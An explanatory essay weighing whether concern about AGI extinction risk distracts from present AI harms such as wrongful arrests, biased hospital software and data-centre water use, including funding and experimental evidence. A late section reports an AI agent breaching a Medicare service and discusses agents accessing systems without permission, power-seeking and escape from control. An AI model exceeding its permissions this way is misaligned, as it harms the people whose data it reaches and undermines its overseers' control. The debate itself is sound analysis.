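In May 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn that AI could learn to destroy humanity. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had left Google in 2019 after organising protests against its military work. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said that warnings like Hinton's distract people from the handful of corporations that decide what AI does and whom it serves. Hinton had said on CNN that Timnit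 Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker found this stunning, because the people who suffer most from today's AI, among them Black people, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, may well find the damage existential.

The argument reached a wider audience in June. At the Munk Debate, a Canadian public event, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell who worked with Gebru) spoke against the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat" (Griffiths, 2023). She suggested that even discussing the possibility was a dangerous distraction from misinformation and bias. Within days the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) quote its claim that "fearmongering narratives about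 existential risks are not constructive", though they think the editorial was irresponsible.

These critics are still active. In May 2026, Bender and Hanna (2026) spent a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, criticizing a recent panel on AI's existential threat hosted by Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator best known for campaigning against inequality. Whittaker (2026), in *Reframing Impact*, contributed to a series of interviews about what the usual AI debate leaves out, timed for that year's summit in New Delhi. Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*, writes about how uneven AI's abilities are. A system may do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same. If so, watching a program succeed for a week is a poor guide to when it will fail, which is a danger for hospitals and courts now, however far off AGI may be.

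### People whom AI already harms

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Face recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a blurry picture of a shoplifter. Two years earlier, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Identifying a suspect is a different task, but the result was a clear warning that such software might work much worse for some people than for others. In 2024, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would stop arresting people based on a face recognition match alone.

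A second case affected far more people. American hospitals and insurers use software to pick out patients who need extra help with complicated illnesses, and by one industry estimate they applied such programs to about 200 million people a year. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in Science that one of the most widely used programs was biased against Black patients. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost and used that as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it automatically selected for extra help, and would have made up 46.5% without the bias. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer to change what the program predicted, which reduced the bias by 84%.

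Even efforts to make AI safer can hurt people. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading and labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could filter such material out of its products. All four workers Time interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them. Whittaker told Context that year that predictions of doom overshadow harms like these, which researchers had been documenting for years.

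The environmental damage is harder to measure. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, a medium-sized data centre uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, roughly what 4,400 Americans use at home. The estimate dates from 2023, and data centres vary a great deal. Nobody outside the industry can produce a reliable total because companies do not publish the data. Legislators could require them to publish it without waiting for a scientific breakthrough, but they would have to spend time on the law.

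None of these harms required anything like AGI. The hospital program used ordinary statistics, and one small team found the fault and largely repaired it. Such cases are the best argument for putting more effort into present harms, but they may make that argument look stronger than it is, because people tend to remember the problems that someone fixed.

### Five claims about what is lost

People who call AGI a distraction may be making any of the claims below, and each needs its own evidence.

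| What AGI takes | What loses out | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | News and debate about present harms | Coverage of present harms falls when coverage of AGI rises |
| Money and skilled people | Research and campaigns on present harms | Donors and researchers move from one to the other |
| Lawmakers' time | Rules for systems already in use | Bills on present harms stall while bills on future systems advance |
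| Scrutiny of companies | Accountability for current products | Companies escape rules they would otherwise have faced |
| Effort on the world's other problems | Work on poverty, climate change and war | Governments or donors cut that work because of AI |

Attention matters partly because it determines who is heard. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that Whittaker co-founded, points out that nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents for a say over face recognition in classrooms. Nurses know things about a ward, and parents about a school, that an engineer does not. AI Now argues that when the subject is a machine that will soon do every job, engineers are treated as the experts on everything, and workers are mentioned only as people who will lose their jobs.

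Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that because money and time are limited, policymakers and researchers should give most of their energy to more urgent problems. It supports continuing some research on AI that pursues the wrong goals, since current models already do this in small ways. But its claim that there is "plenty of time" to prepare for superintelligence now looks badly outdated. In July 2025 Brookings saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a normal human technician, and fourteen months later OpenAI announced its automated research intern.

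*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says that Open Philanthropy alone has directed $336 million to AI safety research. It gives no matching total for work on present harms, so we cannot tell from this how lopsided the funding is. It is also unclear where the money would otherwise have gone. Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which mostly recommends charities that fight disease in poor countries, so money it withdrew from AI safety might go to mosquito nets rather than an audit of hospital software.

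Some critics argue that attention to AGI distracts lawmakers from present harms. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender describe how AI executives met President Biden in 2023 and made voluntary promises about "the most significant sources of AI risks". Hanna and Bender call the promises toothless and think that these hinted at an imaginary apocalypse when they should have addressed wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography. AI Now adds that the race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about current systems, because officials come to see the race as unstoppable.

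Loi and colleagues trace one route by which worry about AGI could have reached Congress. In 2022, a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of access, but showing distraction would also require finding a measure on present harms that Heinrich would otherwise have pushed for.

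Armed forces could be distracted in the same way. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) lists dangers unrelated to superintelligence. Leaders may expect too much of AI and stumble into a long war that AI fails to win. Officers who rely on it may lose the habit of thinking for themselves, and armies may buy software when they should be training people. Lindsay thinks excitement about AGI hides these problems, and he is more worried about the politics of 2027 than about the arrival of superintelligence.

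### What companies gain

Many of the critics suspect an ulterior motive behind the warnings about AGI. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized, it's worse than that* (2023) reported that Whittaker and others saw an attempt to divert the world's attention from bias, disinformation and the scanning of people's phones. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the research institute Gebru founded, called one extinction warning "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm".

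Loi and colleagues argue that a company might prefer to discuss extinction because rules on discrimination or water use would cost it money this year, while superintelligence doesn't threaten investors' returns in the near term. Either people keep control of superintelligence and profits continue, or they lose control and profits stop mattering. A company can therefore look responsible at little expense by funding research on distant dangers.

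The critics disagree about what companies do with the prestige. Hanna and Bender think companies use it to get by with voluntary promises. Lindsay thinks the established companies call for safety regulation because it would burden smaller competitors. Both could be true of different rules, but a theory is hard to test if it counts support for regulation and resistance to it as equally good evidence of self-interest. A better test would be whether companies that warn about extinction worked harder than others to weaken the parts of particular bills that deal with present harms.

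The distraction argument can also serve a company's interests, since a company that wants no limits on its future models has a reason to tell people to worry about something else. Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) name Nick Clegg, long a senior executive at Meta, among those who have used the argument, along with Gebru and Melanie Mitchell. A company's interest in the argument does not make Gebru wrong, just as OpenAI's interests do not make Hinton wrong.

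### AI and the world's other problems

Some critics object to the attention that AI of any kind receives while the planet warms and wars continue. AI Now's best example is Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who told American lawmakers in 2025 that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change, and that it would be better to build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. Schmidt shares the division argument's premise that governments cannot cooperate, but he wants AI sooner as a result.

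AI Now replies that climate policy lacks political will, international cooperation, and money to house people whose homes have become unliveable, and that a machine cannot supply these. Earlier promoters of technical fixes had to explain how the fix would work, but people who promise that AGI will solve climate change can say that the AGI will work out how. Loi and colleagues ask what happens if AI helps to develop fusion power too late, or if it solves the energy problem but leaves towns near data centres short of water.

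This is a serious objection to using AGI as a reason to put off cutting emissions, but it is weaker as a claim about lost resources. The money big technology companies are spending on data centres belongs to shareholders who expect a profit, and few of them would have spent it on refugees. The time of presidents and ministers is a better example of a lost resource, since leaders who spend an hour of a summit on AI have one less hour to discuss a ceasefire.

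### Warning about AGI and trying to build it

Much of the criticism concerns the pursuit of AGI, not warnings about it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall that the industry once concentrated on expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists, while deep learning, the method behind today's models, was neglected for decades. A field that devotes most of its computing power to one vague goal could be repeating that mistake. They would divide computing power among many specific goals and give the people affected more say in choosing them.

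They also describe what they call generality debt. Developers who promise a system that can do anything put off deciding what it is for, and somebody has to do that work later, usually with more trouble. A program for reading chest X-rays can be tested on that task, but for a program sold as useful for everything, even the normal conditions of use are unclear.

Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* reports a 2025 survey in which 77% of the AI researchers who responded preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. This counts against making AGI the goal, but it doesn't show whether they wanted less discussion of AGI's dangers. Some may have answered as they did because those dangers worried them, since someone who fears extinction would probably welcome companies moving most of their computing power away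 from AGI.

AI Now argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because describing AI as powerful enough to end the world advertises it to investors and makes officials eager to have it before China does. OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement mentioned together how much human-level AI could benefit society and how much it could damage it.

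The mechanism is plausible, but AI Now's own historical example suggests that the industry could have got funding without the warnings. In the 1980s, fear of Japan, hope of new weapons and the prospect of business were enough to persuade the Reagan administration to spend a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at general advances in AI and failed even by its own standards.

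### How far the critics agree

Some critics think attention to AGI is wasted because AGI is a fantasy. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, has called it "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes", and the subtitle of his 2025 article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes it as an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero. Hanna and Bender wrote in early 2024 that language models have no ability to reason, and compared them to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. Few people would now make that comparison for systems that have solved a Millennium Prize problem. Such results do less to weaken Mueller's objection to the concept, because better models do not settle what "general" means.

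AlgorithmWatch holds a different position. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously and that people in the future matter, but they reject AGI as the sole focus. They also reject longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

Their objection is to a particular calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and that a trillion people will live if humanity survives. The expected gain is

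0.000001 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 lives.

When projects are compared by expected lives saved, including future lives, one certain to save 10,000 people from a biased hospital program scores 100 times lower than work on AGI risk. If someone raises the assumed future population to a thousand trillion, it scores 100,000 times lower, although nobody has learned anything new about AI or hospitals. Loi and colleagues think the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other, but that in practice this arithmetic is built to override any concern for people alive now.

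Loi and colleagues also distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because these rely on expert opinion about something that has never happened, unlike the chance of a coin landing heads, which can be estimated from many tosses. They also suspect that forecasters favour short, simple paths to disaster over long ones, though they admit that showing this bias exists would take further research. On one longer path, governments might use AI to violate people's rights, which might weaken democracy until countries could no longer cooperate against any great danger. Loi and colleagues consider this about as plausible as AI escaping control.

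The objection is strong against anyone whose argument depends on counting trillions of future people. It is much weaker against Christiano, who estimates the danger to be so high that he could make his case by counting only people alive today.

AlgorithmWatch's own work shows what attention to present harms can involve. During regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, it examined whether chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation worked, and found that they often failed to recognise regional candidates. It also investigates data centres, the working conditions of people who train AI, and algorithmic discrimination.

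### The premises and the evidence they need

The allocation argument that most of these critics share can be put in four premises.

1. The attention, money and skilled time available for AI's problems are limited.
2. AGI takes a substantial share of them.
3. Without AGI, much of that share would go to present harms.
4. It would do more good there.

Attention is limited, since a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has a fixed number of sitting days. But the total that goes to AI need not be fixed. If fear of AGI led a newspaper to hire its first AI reporter, present harms might get more coverage than before. Testing this would require a record of all the attention paid to AI over several years, to show whether the total stayed level while AGI's share grew.

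Measuring AGI's share of attention and effort mostly means counting articles, grants, staff and clauses in bills, and the hard part is classifying them. Research on making models follow instructions could prevent a chatbot from encouraging a suicide and could also prevent a superintelligence from seizing power. Counting all of that research as AGI work overstates the imbalance.

It is hardest to show that effort spent on AGI would otherwise go to present harms, because no one can observe what people would have done instead. If coverage of AGI rises in the same month that coverage of bias falls, the fall may be due to something else, such as a war. Better evidence would come from experiments that test whether stories about extinction reduce people's concern about present harms, or from donors and researchers who switched their focus to AGI and can say what they gave up.

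How much must the switch achieve? Suppose that a fraction *f* of the effort taken away from AGI reaches present harms, where each unit does an amount of good *P*, and that the rest does no good at all. If each unit would have done an amount of good *G* by staying with AGI, the switch is worthwhile when

*f* × *P* > *G*.

If only a fifth of the effort taken from AGI reaches present harms, work on them has to be more than five times as valuable as work on AGI to justify the switch, but if four-fifths reaches them, it only has to be more than 1.25 times as valuable. If attention to AGI does no good, as Mueller's view implies, or does damage by helping the industry, as AI Now believes, *G* is zero or negative and almost any switch is an improvement. AlgorithmWatch cannot rely on this argument, because it thinks some work on long-term risk is worth having. It has to show that AGI now gets too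 much attention, which requires figures for the value of both kinds of work.

The fourth premise needs evidence on what an extra researcher or an extra hearing achieves. Some of this evidence exists for present harms. Obermeyer's team could measure the bias in the hospital program before and after the repair. Nobody can measure the effect of work on AGI this way, because the disaster it is meant to prevent has not happened. Estimates of *G* therefore have to rely partly on the expert forecasts that Loi and colleagues distrust. *G* is close to zero on Lindsay's forecast, but on Christiano's it could exceed the benefit of anything else a government does.

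## The case that both can be addressed, and that future risk deserves its own effort

Some critics of the distraction argument deny that attention to AGI detracts from efforts to address present harms. Others accept that it might, but think the danger from AGI is large enough to justify it. The strength of the first view depends on the evidence about how talk of extinction has affected those efforts.

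### Testing the premises

Swoboda and colleagues examined the effects that critics blame on talk of extinction, asking whether each one happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would take effort away from present harms. One claimed effect is more funding for generative AI, which did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that warnings caused the increase, and they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Some of the new money could also pay for work on present problems.

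Technology executives have a lot of influence over policy, but tobacco and energy executives had it too and generally used it to play risks down. Many academics, politicians and campaigners with no stake in AI companies also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk.

Companies show little sign of consistently steering the public towards future dangers. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American securities regulator that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted the public to focus on catastrophe would have little reason to silence the employees best able to describe the risks. Among policymakers, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

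Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported", though they concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about superintelligence may think this achieves nothing.

Showing that a claim is unsupported does not show that it is false. ChatGPT can explain the investment boom, but warnings about all-powerful AI may still have added to it. Most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and one of the seven researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. The researchers' most durable point is the logical one that, even if all four effects were real, they would amount to distraction only if more effort on one problem meant less on the other.

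### When worries compete

The blogger Scott Alexander examined that condition after the economist Daron Acemoglu urged people to recognise AI's present costs and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence", a line Alexander quotes in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*. His follow-up, *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, points out that the same reasoning sounds odd elsewhere, since nobody tells people to stop worrying about police brutality because the police also fake evidence. Anger about one kind of police abuse tends to increase anger about the other, so the two worries are what economists call complements. Worries about unrelated subjects, such as deadlock in Congress and new variants of COVID-19, hardly affect each other.

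Causes can compete for money. Alexander recalled an article arguing that funds for research into cures for disabilities should go to supporting disabled people instead. That makes sense if one agency has a fixed budget for disability. He thought AI funding worked differently, because the money for long-term AI research came from donors who care about human survival. If they stopped funding AI research, they would probably fund work on nuclear war or pandemics instead.

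However, the fact that a sentence sounds odd is weak evidence about budgets, and Alexander himself suggests that campaigners may avoid attacking each other's causes out of courtesy. The funding has also changed. Loi and colleagues point to Britain's Alignment Project, which combines government, company and philanthropic money. They worry that when extinction research takes a large part of the alignment budget, nearer dangers, such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions, get too little. A public institute with one budget and one staff is much more like Alexander's disability agency than a donor devoted to human survival.

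In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about extinction from AI did not reduce people's concern about its current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this finding about public opinion does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that Acemoglu now thinks the public acknowledges neither AI's real capabilities nor the damage it could do to society. He still sees little evidence that businesses have widely adopted AI for anything except coding.

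### A dispute about whom to trust

If worries so seldom compete, it is puzzling that people make the distraction argument so often about AI. Some of those who fear extinction suspect that they and their critics are really competing for credibility. When a government acts on their warnings, it treats them as authorities, which gives their other opinions more weight. Critics who dismissed them lose credibility, and the critics' own causes may suffer. Police abuse causes no such rivalry because the same campaigners usually oppose both brutality and faked evidence.

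Researchers do form two camps. AI safety has traditionally emphasised control and long-term danger, while AI ethics concentrates on fairness and current harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 conference papers from the two fields. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two.

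But researchers can work separately without being rivals. They usually write with others in their own speciality, and about half of those with two or more papers in the study had used terms from both AI safety and AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model sort 3,555 papers by how they treated the other field, and checked a sample themselves. About 95% did not seriously engage with the other field. Only 32 papers attacked its approach outright, while 59 tried to combine the two approaches. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field's approach.

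The theory about standing may explain why the argument is so heated, but it does not refute the argument. Someone who believes AI cannot cause extinction will naturally think officials are listening to the wrong experts, and may be right. Whether those experts deserve their influence depends on whether the danger is real.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

The philosopher Huw Price thinks people can take the danger seriously without being sure it is real. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

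Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986 engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching after a freezing night because the seals might fail. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real risk was closer to one in 100.

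For AI, Price suggests a safety standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. People would then need to be extraordinarily sure the warnings are wrong before setting them aside.

One objection is that this rule would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a bigger disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems to justify handing over one's wallet. Price replies that the estimates for AI are not minuscule. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

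Price's rule shows that a danger deserves attention, but not how much. The rule also applies to other dangers. Loi and colleagues describe a slower route to disaster, through weakened democracy, that seems likely enough to meet it.

Jones (2025) tries to calculate the right amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* The calculation gives no weight to future generations, so it avoids the arithmetic about trillions of unborn people that Loi and colleagues reject. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its output to limit COVID-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

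The spending must also work. Jones assumes that there is a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, that money can remove at most half of it, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. If the risk is only 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3%. Some spending is worthwhile as long as

*a* × *φ* × *δ* × *V* > 1,

where *δ* is the risk, *φ* is the share of it that money could remove, *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and *a* measures how well the spending works. With Jones's values of 0.5 for *φ*, about 120 for *V* and 6.9 for *a*, the threshold is a risk of about 0.24%.

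That is a low threshold. Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure that there is no danger, but allows a 1% chance that Christiano is right to put the risk at 50% if developers race ahead. The sceptic's overall estimate is 0.5%, twice the threshold. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), using a different model, similarly finds that even a risk of about 1%, in line with the low estimates of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the danger.

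Critics can reasonably answer that such figures are falsely precise, since they rest on the expert opinions that Loi and colleagues distrust. The assumption about how well spending works has even less support, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of research changes the chance of extinction. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 5% of the removable risk, instead of half, Jones's threshold rises to more than 3%.

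The other answer is that the risk may be much lower than experts think. Many of them expect capable AI systems to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading versions of this argument and notes that if they fail, poverty, global health and climate change may deserve more of the effort. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the argument but doubts that it predicts much about most systems. It predicts more about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the case people fear most.

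None of this spending has to be taken from work on present harms. Jones weighs it against consumption, and 1% of GDP would cost each American about $850 a year. The distraction argument matters most where an organisation must divide a fixed budget between present harms and future risk.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a foundation gives present harms a weight of 4 and future risk a weight of 1. Each extra dollar spent on a problem does less good than the one before, so let the value of the work grow with the logarithm of the money. If a share *x* goes to present harms, the total value is

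4 ln *x* + 1 ln(1 − *x*).

The best split is the one at which the last dollar does equal good on both sides:

4 / *x* = 1 / (1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.8.

The foundation should spend 80% on present harms and 20% on future risk. If new evidence makes the future danger four times as likely, the weights become equal and the best split is 50-50.

The example shows that a person can care far more about present harms and still want to fund work on future risk. It also shows that the budget should change when the forecast does, even if neither cause is worthless.

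But the logarithm rules out spending nothing on a problem, because it makes the first dollar spent on each one infinitely valuable. If returns did not diminish at all, everything would go to present harms. A compromise is to replace ln *x* with ln(1 + *sx*), and likewise for future risk, where *s* is the budget divided by the amount at which returns start to fall noticeably. Future risk then gets nothing until *s* is more than 3. A small charity may therefore be right to concentrate on one cause even if a government should pay for both.

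The weights matter even more. If someone counts trillions of future people and gives future risk a weight of 4,000, present harms get 0.1% of the budget. Loi and colleagues also object to treating rights as weights. In their view, a wrongly arrested man has a claim to justice that no benefit elsewhere can cancel.

For most other people, the quarrel over distraction is really about how likely and how large the danger is. Few people would call a 10% chance of everyone dying a distraction, and nobody would want to spend public money on a danger known to be imaginary. *Why They Disagree* (2025) traced the opposing views of the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to their premises. They differ on whether warnings of extinction make testable claims and whether there is a coherent account of how AI could kill everyone. If they agreed on those points, they would have little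 left to argue about.

### The reverse complaint

Some people who fear extinction from AI make the opposite complaint, that bias, copyright and deepfakes use up the attention needed to prepare for larger dangers. Like the critics of attention to AGI, they need evidence that their cause lost attention, that concern about present harms caused the loss, and that the effort would otherwise have gone to future risk.

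Their best example may be Newsom's veto. He rejected the bill on catastrophic risk partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which he thought could be just as disruptive. So concern about other AI risks helped justify rejecting a safeguard against future ones. But Newsom also worried about burdening California's AI companies, and that might have been enough reason for the veto. Swoboda and colleagues do not accept critics' claim that warnings caused the investment boom, since ChatGPT could explain it, and the same caution applies here.

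Effort withdrawn from one problem also probably wouldn't move to the other. A lawyer who represents people after wrongful arrests is unlikely to start studying deceptive AI if the funding for those cases ends. Roytburg and Miller describe engineers' related complaint that calls for "justice" are too vague to build into a model. If the engineers are right, some ethics research is hard to use, but that doesn't mean it takes anything from safety research. Work on bias can also be very specific, as Obermeyer's team showed when it helped repair the hospital program.

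The allocation example can support either complaint. With weights of 4 and 1, if present harms already get 95% of the money, the next dollar does 4/0.95 ≈ 4.2 units of good when spent on present harms and 1/0.05 = 20 units when spent on future risk, so people worried about extinction are right to complain. If present harms get 60%, the figures are 6.7 and 2.5, and the critics are right. Judging either complaint therefore requires knowing how the effort is divided now.

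### Measures that serve both aims

The choice between addressing present harms and future risk matters less when one measure helps with both. An incident-reporting law could require companies to tell a regulator promptly when an AI system causes serious harm or does something nobody authorised. The regulator could keep a single register that lists both a wrongful arrest and an agent that broke into a government database. Investigators could then look for patterns that no single victim or company would notice.

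Audits could work similarly. Outside examiners with access to a model could test whether it treats groups of people differently and whether it can help someone make a weapon. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers on both sides doubt how much current tests prove. Many tests lack a clear definition of what they measure, and a tool meant to detect whether a model is being truthful may only detect the word "not". Better tests would be useful to hospitals now and to governments later.

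The two camps have made little use of this common ground. Among papers that combine the two fields, 13 of 38 from the safety side discuss public oversight, such as audits and incident reporting, compared with only one of 21 from the ethics side. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) argues that attention to extinction may also have overshadowed decades of work on making AI systems robust and reliable, which is useful against both present and future risks.

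Liability, which makes a company pay for the damage its products do, gives developers a reason to prevent any harm they can foresee, without legislators having to list every danger in advance. But it becomes weaker as the damage grows, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $500 billion, but the company can expect to pay only $5 billion, which is 1% of its worth. Liability therefore works much better for a biased hospital program than for a global catastrophe, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. For disasters short of extinction, compulsory insurance could cover some of the damage that companies cannot pay for, but governments would still need rules that apply before the damage happens.

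### Where the aims conflict

The clearest conflict is over open models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, study and change them. People worried about the power of a few companies have good reasons to want this. Outside researchers can examine an open model without permission, and a hospital that depends on one can keep using it if the supplier changes its prices or strategy. People worried about catastrophe point out that criminals can download the model too, that users can remove its safeguards, and that nobody can recall it.

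Neither camp is unanimous. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote one researcher who warns that open access may itself be "colonial" if poorer countries cannot afford to use it. Some researchers propose staged release, in which a developer first gives access to a few outsiders, then to more people as evidence of safety accumulates. This helps auditors but leaves the company in control, which many supporters of open models want to avoid. How openly developers should release a model probably depends on what it can do, since a small translation program poses little risk but one that could help design a pandemic could be disastrous.

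Safeguards can also cause present harms. Methods for removing toxic language from models have made them more biased against marginalised groups, and OpenAI's early filters relied on Kenyan workers who said the job had scarred them. Training a model to both resist attack and protect private data is also mathematically harder than training it to do only one. People who design safeguards therefore need to ask whom their work could harm, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying such conflicts systematically.

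### Have agent incidents made future risk present?

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that none of the conditions for a disaster caused by superintelligence had appeared in 60 years. According to the paper, no AI had improved itself or strategically pursued its own goals, while job losses and concentrated power were already doing damage. It concluded that people should lower their estimates of the risk of near-term catastrophe.

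That argument is weaker after 2026. OpenAI's research intern and the speed-up METR found at Anthropic are a large step towards AI that improves itself unaided, though they do not amount to it. In June, an OpenAI model also breached an Australian Medicare service.

The Medicare breach is a present problem because it affected a public service. It also fits a pattern that safety researchers have warned about for years, in which a capable agent accesses systems without permission. But a breach isn't necessarily evidence of power-seeking, since an agent might break into a database only because that is the quickest way to finish a task.

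How much such an incident should change a forecast depends on how surprising it is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that very capable agents will escape human control, and that a breach like this one is twice as likely if they will. The odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, and the probability rises to about 18%. If careless engineering makes such breaches equally likely either way, the probability stays at 10%. But anyone who counted the absence of warning signs as evidence in 2025 has to count their appearance as evidence too.

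*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic harms and lesser ones, and AI agents illustrate why. After a breach involving an agent, a privacy lawyer wants to know whose data it could reach, and a safety researcher wants to know why it accessed that data. Both need the company to quickly hand over the same records of what the agent did.

Agents also raise problems that neither camp has studied much. Companies increasingly run many copies of the same model, so one fault could appear in thousands of agents at once. Agents that are safe alone may also cause harm when they interact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers that addressed such problems and engaged with both fields.

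Agents that exceed their permissions are therefore a present problem as well as a future risk. Extinction is still only a future risk, because it would require either agents that people could not shut down or people using AI to kill on a scale that nobody has yet attempted.

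## What the evidence shows about attention, money and law

People who call AGI a distraction claim that attention to it leaves less of something for present harms, such as public concern, donors' money or legislators' time. Researchers have run experiments on concern, but for money and law we have only records of what happened.

### Three experiments with headlines

In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in which they showed people news about AI and then asked how they rated its dangers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the results from 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

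One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rate how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They realised that this question could mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In June they asked all three questions.

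The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without a correction three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
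|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
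| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

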